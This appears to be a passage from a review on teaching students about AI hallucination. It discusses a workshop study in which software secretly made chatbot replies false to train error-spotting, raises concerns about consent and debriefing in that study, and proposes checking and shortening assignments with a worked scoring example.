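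A separate model first graded the student's instructions for clarity, specific rules and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the reply to make it false while keeping the chatbot's style. It stopped once the instructions improved. Students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

At least some students noticed. One middle-school student saw the chatbot "hallucinating a lot", added a rule to double-check information, and reported that this "helped a lot". The rule may have helped only because clearer rules switched off the rewriting. The rewriting could therefore teach students that good instructions cure hallucination, which isn't true of real chatbots.

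Middle- and high-school students rated their own awareness of hallucination higher after the workshops. The workshops had no comparison group, and higher self-ratings don't show that the students could catch more errors. Middle-school students built ten chatbots that gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student called both of their chatbots trustworthy, including one designed to be wrong, because both did what they were meant to do.

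An ethics board approved the study, parents gave written consent and the children agreed to take part. But agreeing to join a workshop doesn't show that they knew the software would alter replies. All students did the same activities whether or not they had consent for the research, so some may have received false replies without being part of the study. The description of the mechanism doesn't mention anyone telling students afterwards which replies were false.

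Concealing the errors makes it possible to measure what students would normally notice, since students who expect errors look harder for them. Concealment matters much less for teaching. A teacher can announce that some replies will be false without revealing which, then go through them at the end so that nobody leaves with a false belief. The youngest pupils in the study did something similar when they examined and revised replies that contained AI-generated mistakes.

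### Assignments that check or shorten AI text

In the algorithms course described earlier, students who evaluated AI solutions did about as well on the midterm as students who solved the exercises. Checking AI solutions is therefore a reasonable exercise, though not clearly a better one. It probably works best on material students have already studied, since Shoufan and Esmaeil found that computer engineering students mostly caught hallucinations in coding and technical topics, which they knew well.

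Checking may also need to count towards the grade. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared with AI designed worse lessons than those who prepared by reading. The study recommends requiring evidence-based checks and revision and making them count in assessment, but it didn't test that version of the course.

Marking should penalise students for rejecting true claims as well as for missing false ones. Suppose an AI passage makes ten claims, three of them false, and students earn a point for each false claim they find and lose one for each true claim they reject. A student who rejects everything scores 3 − 7 = −4, one who accepts everything scores 0, and one who finds two false claims but rejects one true claim scores 2 − 1 = 1. Asking for a source with each verdict makes guessing harder.

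To address empty text, a teacher can ask students to shorten a passage without losing any of its claims. For example, this invented sentence has 23 words: "Water, one of the most remarkable substances on our planet, generally expands when it is heated, although between 0°C and 4°C it contracts." A good revision has 12: "Water expands when heated, except between 0°C and 4°C, when it contracts." A student who cuts it to "Water expands when heated" has removed the exception along with the padding, and the result is wrong for water at 2°C. The exercise is worth trying because it makes students decide which words the claims need and leaves them with fewer words to check, though this reasoning doesn't show that it works.

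Broader reviews also favour this kind of structure. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) describes studies in which general chatbots without such support harmed critical thinking. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) covers a report that raises the same concern, but also cites a US study in which teachers who used AI saved nearly six hours a week. Teachers could spend some of that time reading chat logs and marking students' checks. Neither document is official guidance for schools.
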